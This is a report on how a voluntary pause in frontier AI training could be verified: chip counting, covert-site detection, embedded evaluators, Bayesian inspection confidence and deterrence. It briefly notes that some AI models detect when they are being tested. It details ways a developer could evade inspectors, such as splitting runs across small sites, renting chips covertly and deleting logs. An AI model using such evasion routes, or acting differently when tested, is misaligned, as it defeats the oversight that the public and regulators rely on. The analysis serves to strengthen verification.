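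The IAEA still depends largely on outside help to find undeclared sites. According to Baker, national intelligence agencies volunteer tips, the IAEA adds its own limited information, and inspectors then investigate the suspect site. Inspectors make such visits far more often under the Additional Protocol because the political bar is much lower.

The IAEA's yearly safeguards statement reflects the difference. For a country with only the older type of agreement, the agency concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a country that has the Additional Protocol in force and has passed a wider evaluation, it concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency bases this broader conclusion on having looked for undeclared material and activities and found no indication of them.

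Baker knows of no major failure of the strongest inspection systems, which detected the few serious violations that countries are known to have attempted. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a secret programme that nobody ever found.

A verifier of a training pause would have less physical evidence than a nuclear inspector has. Uranium enrichment leaves particles behind, and a nuclear test sends out waves that an international network of 300 sensor stations can detect. Training leaves no such traces. The chips are the most conspicuous thing it needs, but an H100 that has trained a model for 90 days looks just like one that has served a model to customers, and the developer can carry the finished weights away on a single disk.

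### Counting chips from the factory onwards

An inspector at a nuclear plant adds up what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with what is there. A verifier could do the same with chips:

$$M = P - S - F$$

Here $P$ is the number of chips the developer received, according to suppliers' records, $S$ is the number it can prove it sold or scrapped, and $F$ is the number inspectors find at its declared sites. The remainder, $M$, is the number missing. Suppose suppliers delivered 112,000 H100s to the developer in the example, and it can prove it sold or scrapped 9,000 of them. If inspectors find the declared 100,000, then 3,000 are missing. Over 90 days, those could supply 6.5 million chip-hours, three times as many as the hidden copy of the frozen model used.

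Chips should be easier to count than uranium, which often comes as a powder or a liquid that inspectors have to weigh and sample. Each server has a serial number, and a chip can have one too, so an inventory could in principle be exact. The count could start at the factories, because only a handful of companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC, make advanced chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI proposes monitoring these companies to check that new chips do not rely on banned research. Inspectors could also use that access to count the chips leaving each factory.

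Most of the errors would arise later, as chips pass through server makers, resellers and rental companies. Some chips fail, smugglers divert others, and many left the factories before anyone kept such an account. Even a 1% error in the ten million chips that Shavit assumed worldwide is 100,000 chips, as many as the developer in the example owns.

No measured error rate seems to exist for this kind of chip account. Baker describes how inspections adapted from nuclear arms control could protect it with at least three layers of defence. A rough calculation suggests that these inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones, provided the rules cover only compute-intensive work in data centres. Nobody has tried this design on real chips. Baker also notes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, which is a reason to start a chip account before it can be complete.

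At the declared sites, inspectors can pick serial numbers from the list and ask to see the chips. If the developer had moved 1,000 of its chips elsewhere and still listed them, about 300 random picks would probably reveal that some were missing, as with memory snapshots. The developer might bring in substitutes if it had time, so the inspectors should give very little notice.

Inspecting undeclared sites requires stronger legal powers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member country, and that country has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power. Scher suggests having an international judge, approved by the host country, issue search warrants so that local officials can't block a search or warn the owner. Such an inspection could establish a lot about one building, but someone must first have a reason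 to suspect it.

### Looking for the building

A secret data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide. The chips alone draw up to 70 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling roughly double that. Satellites can photograph the large electrical connection and cooling equipment that such a site needs, and the electricity company would know about the site.

A hidden run on 1,000 chips needs only about 1.4 megawatts, which is as much as many factories use. The chips fit into 125 servers, or about 30 racks, so one large room is enough. Satellite images and electricity data can help to find a large new data centre, but they would probably miss a run this small. Neither reveals what the chips are computing.

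The developer could make each site even less conspicuous by dividing the run. Training a trillion-weight model fills the memory of at least 175 H100s, so each site would need at least that many chips to hold a full copy. The developer could use four sites with 250 chips each, and each site would draw about 350 kilowatts.

These sites could not exchange gradients at every step over an ordinary internet connection, but they could train separately and combine their changes once a day. Sending 2 terabytes at one gigabit a second takes about four and a half hours. It is uncertain how well such a large model would learn this way. Scher suggests that an international agreement might ban research on decentralised training, because better methods would undermine verification.

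Smaller runs may not need any such exchange. Each of the separately trained experts that Clymer cites would take about 52 days on a single eight-chip server. Research experiments can be just as small. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project trying to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

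A developer that rents chips doesn't need a building to house them. At a plausible price of two to three dollars per chip-hour, the hidden run's 2.16 million chip-hours would cost between four and seven million dollars, which a large company could conceal among its other expenses. A cloud provider would notice a customer that kept 1,000 chips busy for months, but it might not know who was behind the order. The developer could also divide the order among several providers.

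Intelligence agencies could help by tracing payments for chip rentals, intercepting communications, recruiting informants and watching whom a company hires. Investigators could also pose as members of a secret project to find out which chip owners would rent to one. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and prohibited interference with that monitoring. Scher expects intelligence and whistleblowers to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. But he thinks AI research is harder to find than a weapons programme, because it needs relatively few chips and has no other conspicuous physical input.

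Iraq also shows how unreliable intelligence can be. Western agencies underestimated its nuclear programme before 1991. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war partly because of intelligence about banned weapons, but investigators later found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. Clymer's guess that a verifier might overlook about 5% of the chips is based on a comparison with military equipment, not on a search for chips, so it deserves little weight as an error estimate.

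### Records inside the company

An easier way to find some hidden runs is to check the developer's own records. On a large cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and usually logs who started each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. A verifier could compare these logs with the account of spare capacity, search the developer's storage for unexplained files of the right size, and check the developer's cloud bills for undeclared chips.

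The developer's own records are good for catching honest mistakes, such as a fine-tuning job that a research team left running or a small rented cluster that head office forgot about. But a dishonest developer can delete log entries or start a job without using the scheduler. The verifier should therefore compare the developer's records with other companies' records, such as the cloud provider's invoices, the electricity supplier's bills and the chipmaker's delivery records. To hide a run, the developer would have to make its own records match these or persuade the other companies to help.

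*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing an international ban on certain AI research, a wider task than checking a pause. Many of them concern companies that a verifier already knows about. Scher divides the mechanisms into four groups and ranks those in each group by priority, based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits. He does not give scores or success rates.

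| Purpose | Number | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Controlled work environments |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Restricting chips to approved models |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous technology | 3 | Preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research | Keeping algorithms and data secure |

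(The order applies only within a group. Five of the 28, including the whole last group, are not verification in the usual sense.)

The code review at the top of the second group would use an AI system to screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Deciding whether code contains a forbidden research idea is difficult, but a pause on all training makes the job easier because the reviewer mainly has to find code that updates a model's weights. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the review covers all the code that runs and that nobody has tricked the AI system. Scher also suggests keeping a cryptographically signed ledger of the company's code for later audit, so that the developer could not secretly change the code's history.

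Other mechanisms in the catalogue are cheap but weak. A company could have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. American law already requires chief executives to sign similar statements about financial reports and makes false certification a crime. Scher considers the employee statements ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

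Outside evaluators could also test the developer's models before and after the pause. A large improvement on hard tasks would need an explanation. The tests might expose the hidden copy once the developer uses it openly, but evaluators can't test a model they don't know about. A higher score isn't proof of training either, because better software around an unchanged model can raise it, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

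### Employees who know about the run

Whistleblowers could reveal a run that appears in no record. Scher gives whistleblowing the highest priority for finding covert projects and considers it easy to set up, since it mainly needs a secure and anonymous channel. Rewards may help. A US programme pays people who report securities violations 10% to 30% of the money the authorities collect, and has paid more than two billion dollars since 2010. A voluntary pause has no equivalent programme, and because breaking the pause may not be illegal, there may be no penalties to fund one.

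The chance that somebody reports a run depends on how many people know about it. If each of them has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64% when 20 people know and 23% when five do. The real figures are probably lower, because a developer would choose people it trusts.

Automation further reduces the number of people involved. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research on AI by the time an international agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts who might feel uneasy about it. However, inspectors can monitor AI systems much more closely than they could lawfully monitor employees.

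Staff also have to feel safe talking to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make a lack of reports much weaker evidence that there are no undeclared chips or runs.

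### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company without being employed by it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic said the evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Later that month, six companies signed a document at the White House containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

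Someone with an engineer's access could do much of the searching described above. They could read the scheduler's logs, ask why certain chips were busy at night and investigate unfamiliar checkpoints. The value of the promise depends on whether the evaluators may look wherever they like.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

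Evaluators responded to the September promises with their own demands. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for access to the same systems, data, tools and rooms that senior employees use for comparable risk assessments. It also calls for private conversations with staff and protection against retaliation, and says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, does not appear to meet that last condition, because the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation.

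Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around claims. The developer makes a specific claim about safety, and the evaluators try to verify or refute it. This would suit a pause well, since "we ran no training on these chips between these dates" is a specific claim. But Apollo designed its principles for a different danger, AI models that secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims to test:

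- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers
- strong tests find no tendency to do so
- the model never tried it during use inside the company
- monitors would detect reasoning about it

None of these is about whether a training run took place. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) includes a more relevant claim, that monitors cover every setting in which a company uses its models internally. To test this claim, evaluators need a complete list of those settings, and compiling it could reveal undeclared work.

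### The appointments so far

Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access conduct narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

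OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire are more restrictive. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. They can suggest which employees to speak to, but OpenAI decides. METR's first assessment concerns alignment in only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can sample checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, which seems right given these limits.

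Studying one training run in depth, like checking a valid training record, doesn't necessarily reveal other runs. METR may learn a great deal about how OpenAI trained one model, including things the company overlooked, but it would have no particular reason to come across a second run on other chips.

The public has to rely on evaluators' reports, so it also matters what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. Apollo can now publish unfavourable findings about OpenAI, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.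 If an engineer told Apollo about an undeclared run, Apollo could not publish the details on the engineer's word alone. It could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

Evidence about a pause would be especially sensitive because a finding that no training took place would depend on compute and training information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both as examples of what the company cannot share publicly. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with most of its strongest evidence redacted. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers could not check the reasoning. A report on a pause might have the same limitation, and outsiders would have to decide how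 much they trust METR.

None of the evaluations announced by early December could support a finding that a company did no training, because none covers that question. METR's access at Anthropic might support the narrower finding that METR's staff saw no sign of undeclared training in the systems they examined. To support even that, they would need to have been there from the first day of the pause and to have looked at the scheduler's logs, the storage and the cloud accounts.

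Charnock and colleagues mention that embedded evaluators could later be used to check compliance with future commitments to slow down. They recommend continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months and a route for taking serious concerns to the board, and they discuss unannounced visits as an option. For a pause, the evaluators would also need permission to question any employee and to obtain records directly from cloud providers and chip suppliers. Even unrestricted access to the developer's internal systems would not reveal a data hall rented under another company's name.

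## How much confidence a clean inspection gives

Suppose the inspectors report after 90 days that they found no hidden training. The developer may have kept its promise, or the checks may have missed a hidden run. To estimate the chance of a hidden run, a verifier needs to know the checks' detection and false-alarm rates and to judge how likely cheating was before the inspection.

### From a result to a probability

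Imagine 1,000 developers that each announce a pause. If 100 of them train in secret, the prior chance of cheating is 10%. Suppose the checks detect 90% of hidden runs and wrongly flag 1% of honest developers:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained in secret | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Kept the pause | 9 | 891 | 900 |

Of the 901 developers with a clean result, 10 cheated, so a clean result lowers the chance of cheating from 10% to about 1.1%. Of the 99 flagged developers, 90 cheated, so an alarm raises the chance to about 91%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any rates. If $\pi$ is the prior chance, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

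$$P(\text{cheated} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{(1-d)\,\pi}{(1-d)\,\pi + (1-f)(1-\pi)}$$

If only 1% of 1,000 developers cheat, the same checks flag 9 of the 10 cheats and about 10 of the 990 honest developers. Only about 48% of the flagged developers have cheated, while a clean result lowers the probability that a developer has cheated from 1% to 0.1%.

Nobody knows how often companies break training pauses, so people will disagree about the prior, but they can still agree on how much the inspection should change it. A clean result multiplies the odds of cheating by $(1-d)/(1-f)$, which is about a tenth here, and an alarm multiplies them by $d/f$, or 90. A rival company that put the chance of cheating at 50% before the inspection would put it at about 9% after a clean result.

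Halving the share of missed training runs halves the odds that training took place despite a clean result, whereas reducing false alarms hardly changes those odds. The reliability of an alarm depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and little on the share of missed runs. With a prior of 1%, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the probability that an alarm is correct from 48% to 90%.

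For a test based only on training records, both factors are exactly 1 when the run is unrecorded, so a clean result should not change the verifier's belief.

### A detection rate belongs to a size of run

A claim that the checks detect 90% of hidden runs means little without the size of those runs. Suppose the chips could take the memory snapshots that Shavit proposed, and an inspector read 300 of them from randomly chosen chips in the example fleet. The table assumes no false alarms and a 10% prior chance of a run of each size.

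| Chips used for 90 days | Chance of detection | Chance of such a run after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 26% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 3% | 9.7% |

The same inspection makes a 1,000-chip run very unlikely and leaves a 10-chip run almost as likely as before. A usable finding therefore has to name a size:

> Between day 0 and day 90, no training run of 2.16 million chip-hours or more took place on the 100,000 declared chips. The checks would have detected such a run with at least 95% probability.

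The last sentence gives a detection rate, which readers could easily mistake for a 95% chance that no run took place. The actual chance also depends on how likely a run was before the inspection.

Detection and false-alarm rates hold only for conditions like those of the test that produced them. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the day-long power test detected 87% of well-concealed runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At those rates, a clean day would lower a 10% prior probability of a concealed run to 1.4%. But the main run in those simulations used about 90% of a site's AI power, so a verifier cannot apply the 87% to a run that uses 1%.

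Longer observation doesn't always let the verifier rule out a smaller amount of hidden computing. It averages out random errors in a power meter, but the lowest limit that Kimpson and colleagues found for hidden computing, 5.9% of the machine's capacity, already assumes a perfect meter. Watching for 90 days instead of one would leave that percentage unchanged, because the uncertainty about how much energy the work needs grows in proportion to the energy used.

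The size limit in a finding also becomes outdated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that better algorithms make small amounts of computing more capable, and better distributed training lets developers combine small sites. It warns that verifiers may be unable to exempt data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 1% of the fleet would allow as much progress a year later as 2% does now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that verification probably cannot keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. Verification could instead give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

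### Combining checks

If two independent checks each miss 20% of hidden runs, together they miss

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%.$$

However, each additional check also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, two independent checks wrongly flag about 2% of honest developers, and six wrongly flag nearly 6%. With two checks, the verifier could require both to raise an alarm, which would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but detect only 64% of hidden runs.

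The 4% figure depends on the checks failing for different reasons. Suppose both examine only the chips on the inspectors' list, and 15% of hidden runs use chips that are missing from it. Each check may still miss 20% of runs overall, but together they miss

$$0.15 + 0.85 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.85}\right)^2 \approx 15.3\%.$$

More checks on the listed chips could never lower this below 15%. Even that figure is an average over developers who may not know that some chips are missing from the list. A developer who did know would always put its run on the unlisted chips, where neither check would detect it.

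Repeating a single check has the same weakness. If a disguise fools a power meter today, it will probably fool it tomorrow.

A developer can also choose which part of the inspection to try to evade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats an inspection system as roughly as strong as its weakest part. Suppose an inspection would catch 99% of hidden runs on declared chips but only 40% of those on undeclared chips. A careful developer would use undeclared chips, so the verifier should assume a 40% chance of catching a hidden run, and strengthening the checks on declared chips would add almost nothing.

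The developer could also split a run between the declared chips and chips elsewhere, keeping each part below the size that the verifier looks for. The review suggests setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit. To rule out a run of 1% of the fleet's capacity, the verifier would then have to rule out 0.5% on the declared chips and the same amount elsewhere.

### Six layers and what they share

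The review describes six "largely independent" layers of verification. Each would cover every step, from checking declared work to finding undeclared chips:

| Layer | What it depends on | What it shares with other layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | Chipmakers and firmware | The search for chip factories and older chips |
| Network taps | Vetted taps and secure computers that analyse the data | The secure computers, and the search for chips |
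| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Vetted sensors and secure computers that rerun declared work | The secure computers, and the search for chips |
| Whistleblowers | The number and loyalty of the people who know | Enough people knowing about the run |
| Interviews | Whether those people can lie convincingly | Enough people knowing about the run |
| National intelligence | The agencies' skill and access | Partly the same people, although agencies can also intercept communications |

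The three technical layers have more in common than their separate equipment suggests. There are two ways to deal with undeclared chips, and both depend on finding the factories that make the hardware. One is to build chips or servers that block forbidden work, which may also require finding older chips that lack this restriction. The other is to track chips from the factory onwards.

Training across thousands of consumer devices could defeat all three technical layers at once, because those layers monitor AI chips. It would probably involve many people, so the other three layers might still work. A small, carefully chosen team would make a leak less likely but leave the technical checks in place. Developers have not usually worked in small teams. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's, and Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254. A secret run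 that continues training an existing model would need far fewer people.

Sometimes one layer makes another harder to defeat. A government that wanted to disable a chip's security features might need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to tamper with the hardware or factory staff to replace the design. An expert with manufacturing experience told the review's researchers that many people in a chip company would normally know about a design change because it needs several rounds of approval. Any of these people could report the tampering, even if they knew nothing about the training.

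The six layers are designed for violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a run on 1,000 chips is at or below the bottom of their range. According to the review, developers will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers solve many remaining problems. Until then, most of the protection comes from layers that depend on people, and the failures of those layers are likely to be related. For example, employees of one company may all trust the same executive or fear being fired.

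### Why a developer might not take the risk

An inspection can deter cheating even if it would catch only some cheats. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* formalised this idea for cryptography in 2007. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that participants follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, or that they will do anything to cheat. Aumann and Lindell described a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. They thought this fitted many companies, politicians and diplomats.

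Some cryptographic protocols guarantee that honest participants will detect any attempt to cheat with at least a set probability, called the deterrence factor. In one such protocol, one participant prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens one at random and checks it. Someone who tampers with one copy has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to 90%. The 50% version takes about twice as much work as a protocol that assumes everyone follows the rules, and much less than one that protects against participants who will do anything.

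In a 2026 design for checking AI computing between rival countries, Cankaya applied the same reasoning. If $P$ is the cost of exposure and $G$ the expected gain from cheating, cheating does not pay when

$$d\,P > G.$$

This condition, unlike the earlier one for fining a faked training record, covers cases where the cheater keeps the gain even after being caught. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. At 50% it has to be more than twice the gain, and at 90% more than about 1.1 times. Making detection reasonably likely therefore achieves most of the reduction in the required penalty, and the last few percentage points add little.

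Cankaya also argues that the need for secrecy puts a cheating developer at a disadvantage. It has to avoid detection every time, whereas an attacker who does not mind exposure can try again after each failure. If each of ten separate violations has a 10% chance of detection, the chance that the verifier notices at least one is 65%. Cankaya acknowledges that this disadvantage is smaller if the developer can practise on a copy of the inspection equipment. The developer might then cheat only when it has a method that reliably works.

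Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of $d$. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some methods so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others secret so that a developer cannot be sure it has found a way around all of them.

### False accusations

Aumann and Lindell's definition allows an accusation only when someone really has cheated. Physical checks can't guarantee this because, as Cankaya notes, a failed match between hashes might come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse makes cheating less risky for developers.

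False accusations also weaken deterrence directly. A developer that might face the penalty even if it behaves honestly has less reason to do so. Taking this into account, the condition becomes

$$(d - f)\,P > G.$$

If the checks flag half of the cheats and 10% of honest developers, the penalty has to be 2.5 times the gain from cheating, instead of the two times needed when no honest developers are flagged. If the checks flag cheats and honest developers equally often, as a record-only test does, no penalty deters cheating.

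When deterrence succeeds and few developers cheat, a larger share of alarms is false. At a prior of 1%, a single alarm raises the chance of cheating to only 48%, so the verifier should treat it as a reason to investigate. A second alarm from an independent check with the same error rates raises that chance to about 99%, while a clean second check lowers it to about 8%.

Cankaya wants both sides to study common false alarms beforehand and agree on steps for investigating new ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a possible sequence: asking for an explanation, inspecting the suspicious area more closely, using more intrusive methods and, in extreme cases, switching off some or all of the chips. It also suggests partial penalties, so that a developer can't commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

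More exact tests would also help, because a developer could not blame a mismatch on rounding under the bit-for-bit recomputation that Cankaya tested. A hardware fault or an incomplete declaration could still produce a mismatch, but investigators could repeat the calculation and look for the cause.

A verifier that detects cheating may also have to convince others that it happened. In Aumann and Lindell's original model, a participant who catches a cheater can't prove it to outsiders, which *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes as a drawback. Later protocols let an honest participant produce evidence of cheating that anyone can check, and according to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), they can do this without revealing honest participants' private data. Signed hashes and a failed recomputation might provide similar evidence about AI work,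 but an unusual power reading would be much easier to dispute.

### Large gains and missing penalties

A developer might believe that a hidden training run would put it permanently ahead of its rivals. No realistic fine would outweigh the gain it expected, and a company or country that succeeded might be too powerful to punish.

Cankaya replies that evasion should be "either very likely to be caught, or too small to be consequential". A fixed penalty can deter small runs even when they are hard to find, provided they bring little benefit. At the detection rates in the snapshot table, a $1 billion penalty would deter a 1,000-chip run worth up to $950 million to the developer, but would deter a 10-chip run only if it was worth less than about $30 million. Cankaya leaves open how large a hidden run has to be before it matters, and whether the answer differs for inference and reinforcement learning.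 Without an answer, we can't tell whether the inequality holds for the smaller runs.

There may also be more ways to discover a large project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that no single intelligence method would defeat a determined government, but several together could reveal a secret project. Finding one site could expose the rest. If a developer split its training run across four sites and each had an independent 20% chance of discovery, investigators would have a 59% chance of finding at least one.

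The speed of detection also matters. If the verifier finds the run on day 10 and erases the partly trained weights, the developer loses most of the expected gain. Erasing the weights helps little if the run finishes before anyone notices.

There is no agreed penalty for a company that breaks a pause it announced itself. Aumann and Lindell thought that the threat of embarrassment, bad press and a damaged reputation would be enough to restrain many businesses. That may be true of a developer that depends on cautious customers and staff, but the threat is a weak reason to trust one that expects to gain a decisive lead.

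Governments have stronger options. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of shared benefits, and cyber or physical attacks. Companies could agree on financial penalties before a joint pause begins, perhaps with money that a third party holds until the pause ends. If one company broke the agreement, its rivals could also resume their own training. That would reduce the cheat's lead, but it would also end the pause, and rivals might do it after a false alarm.
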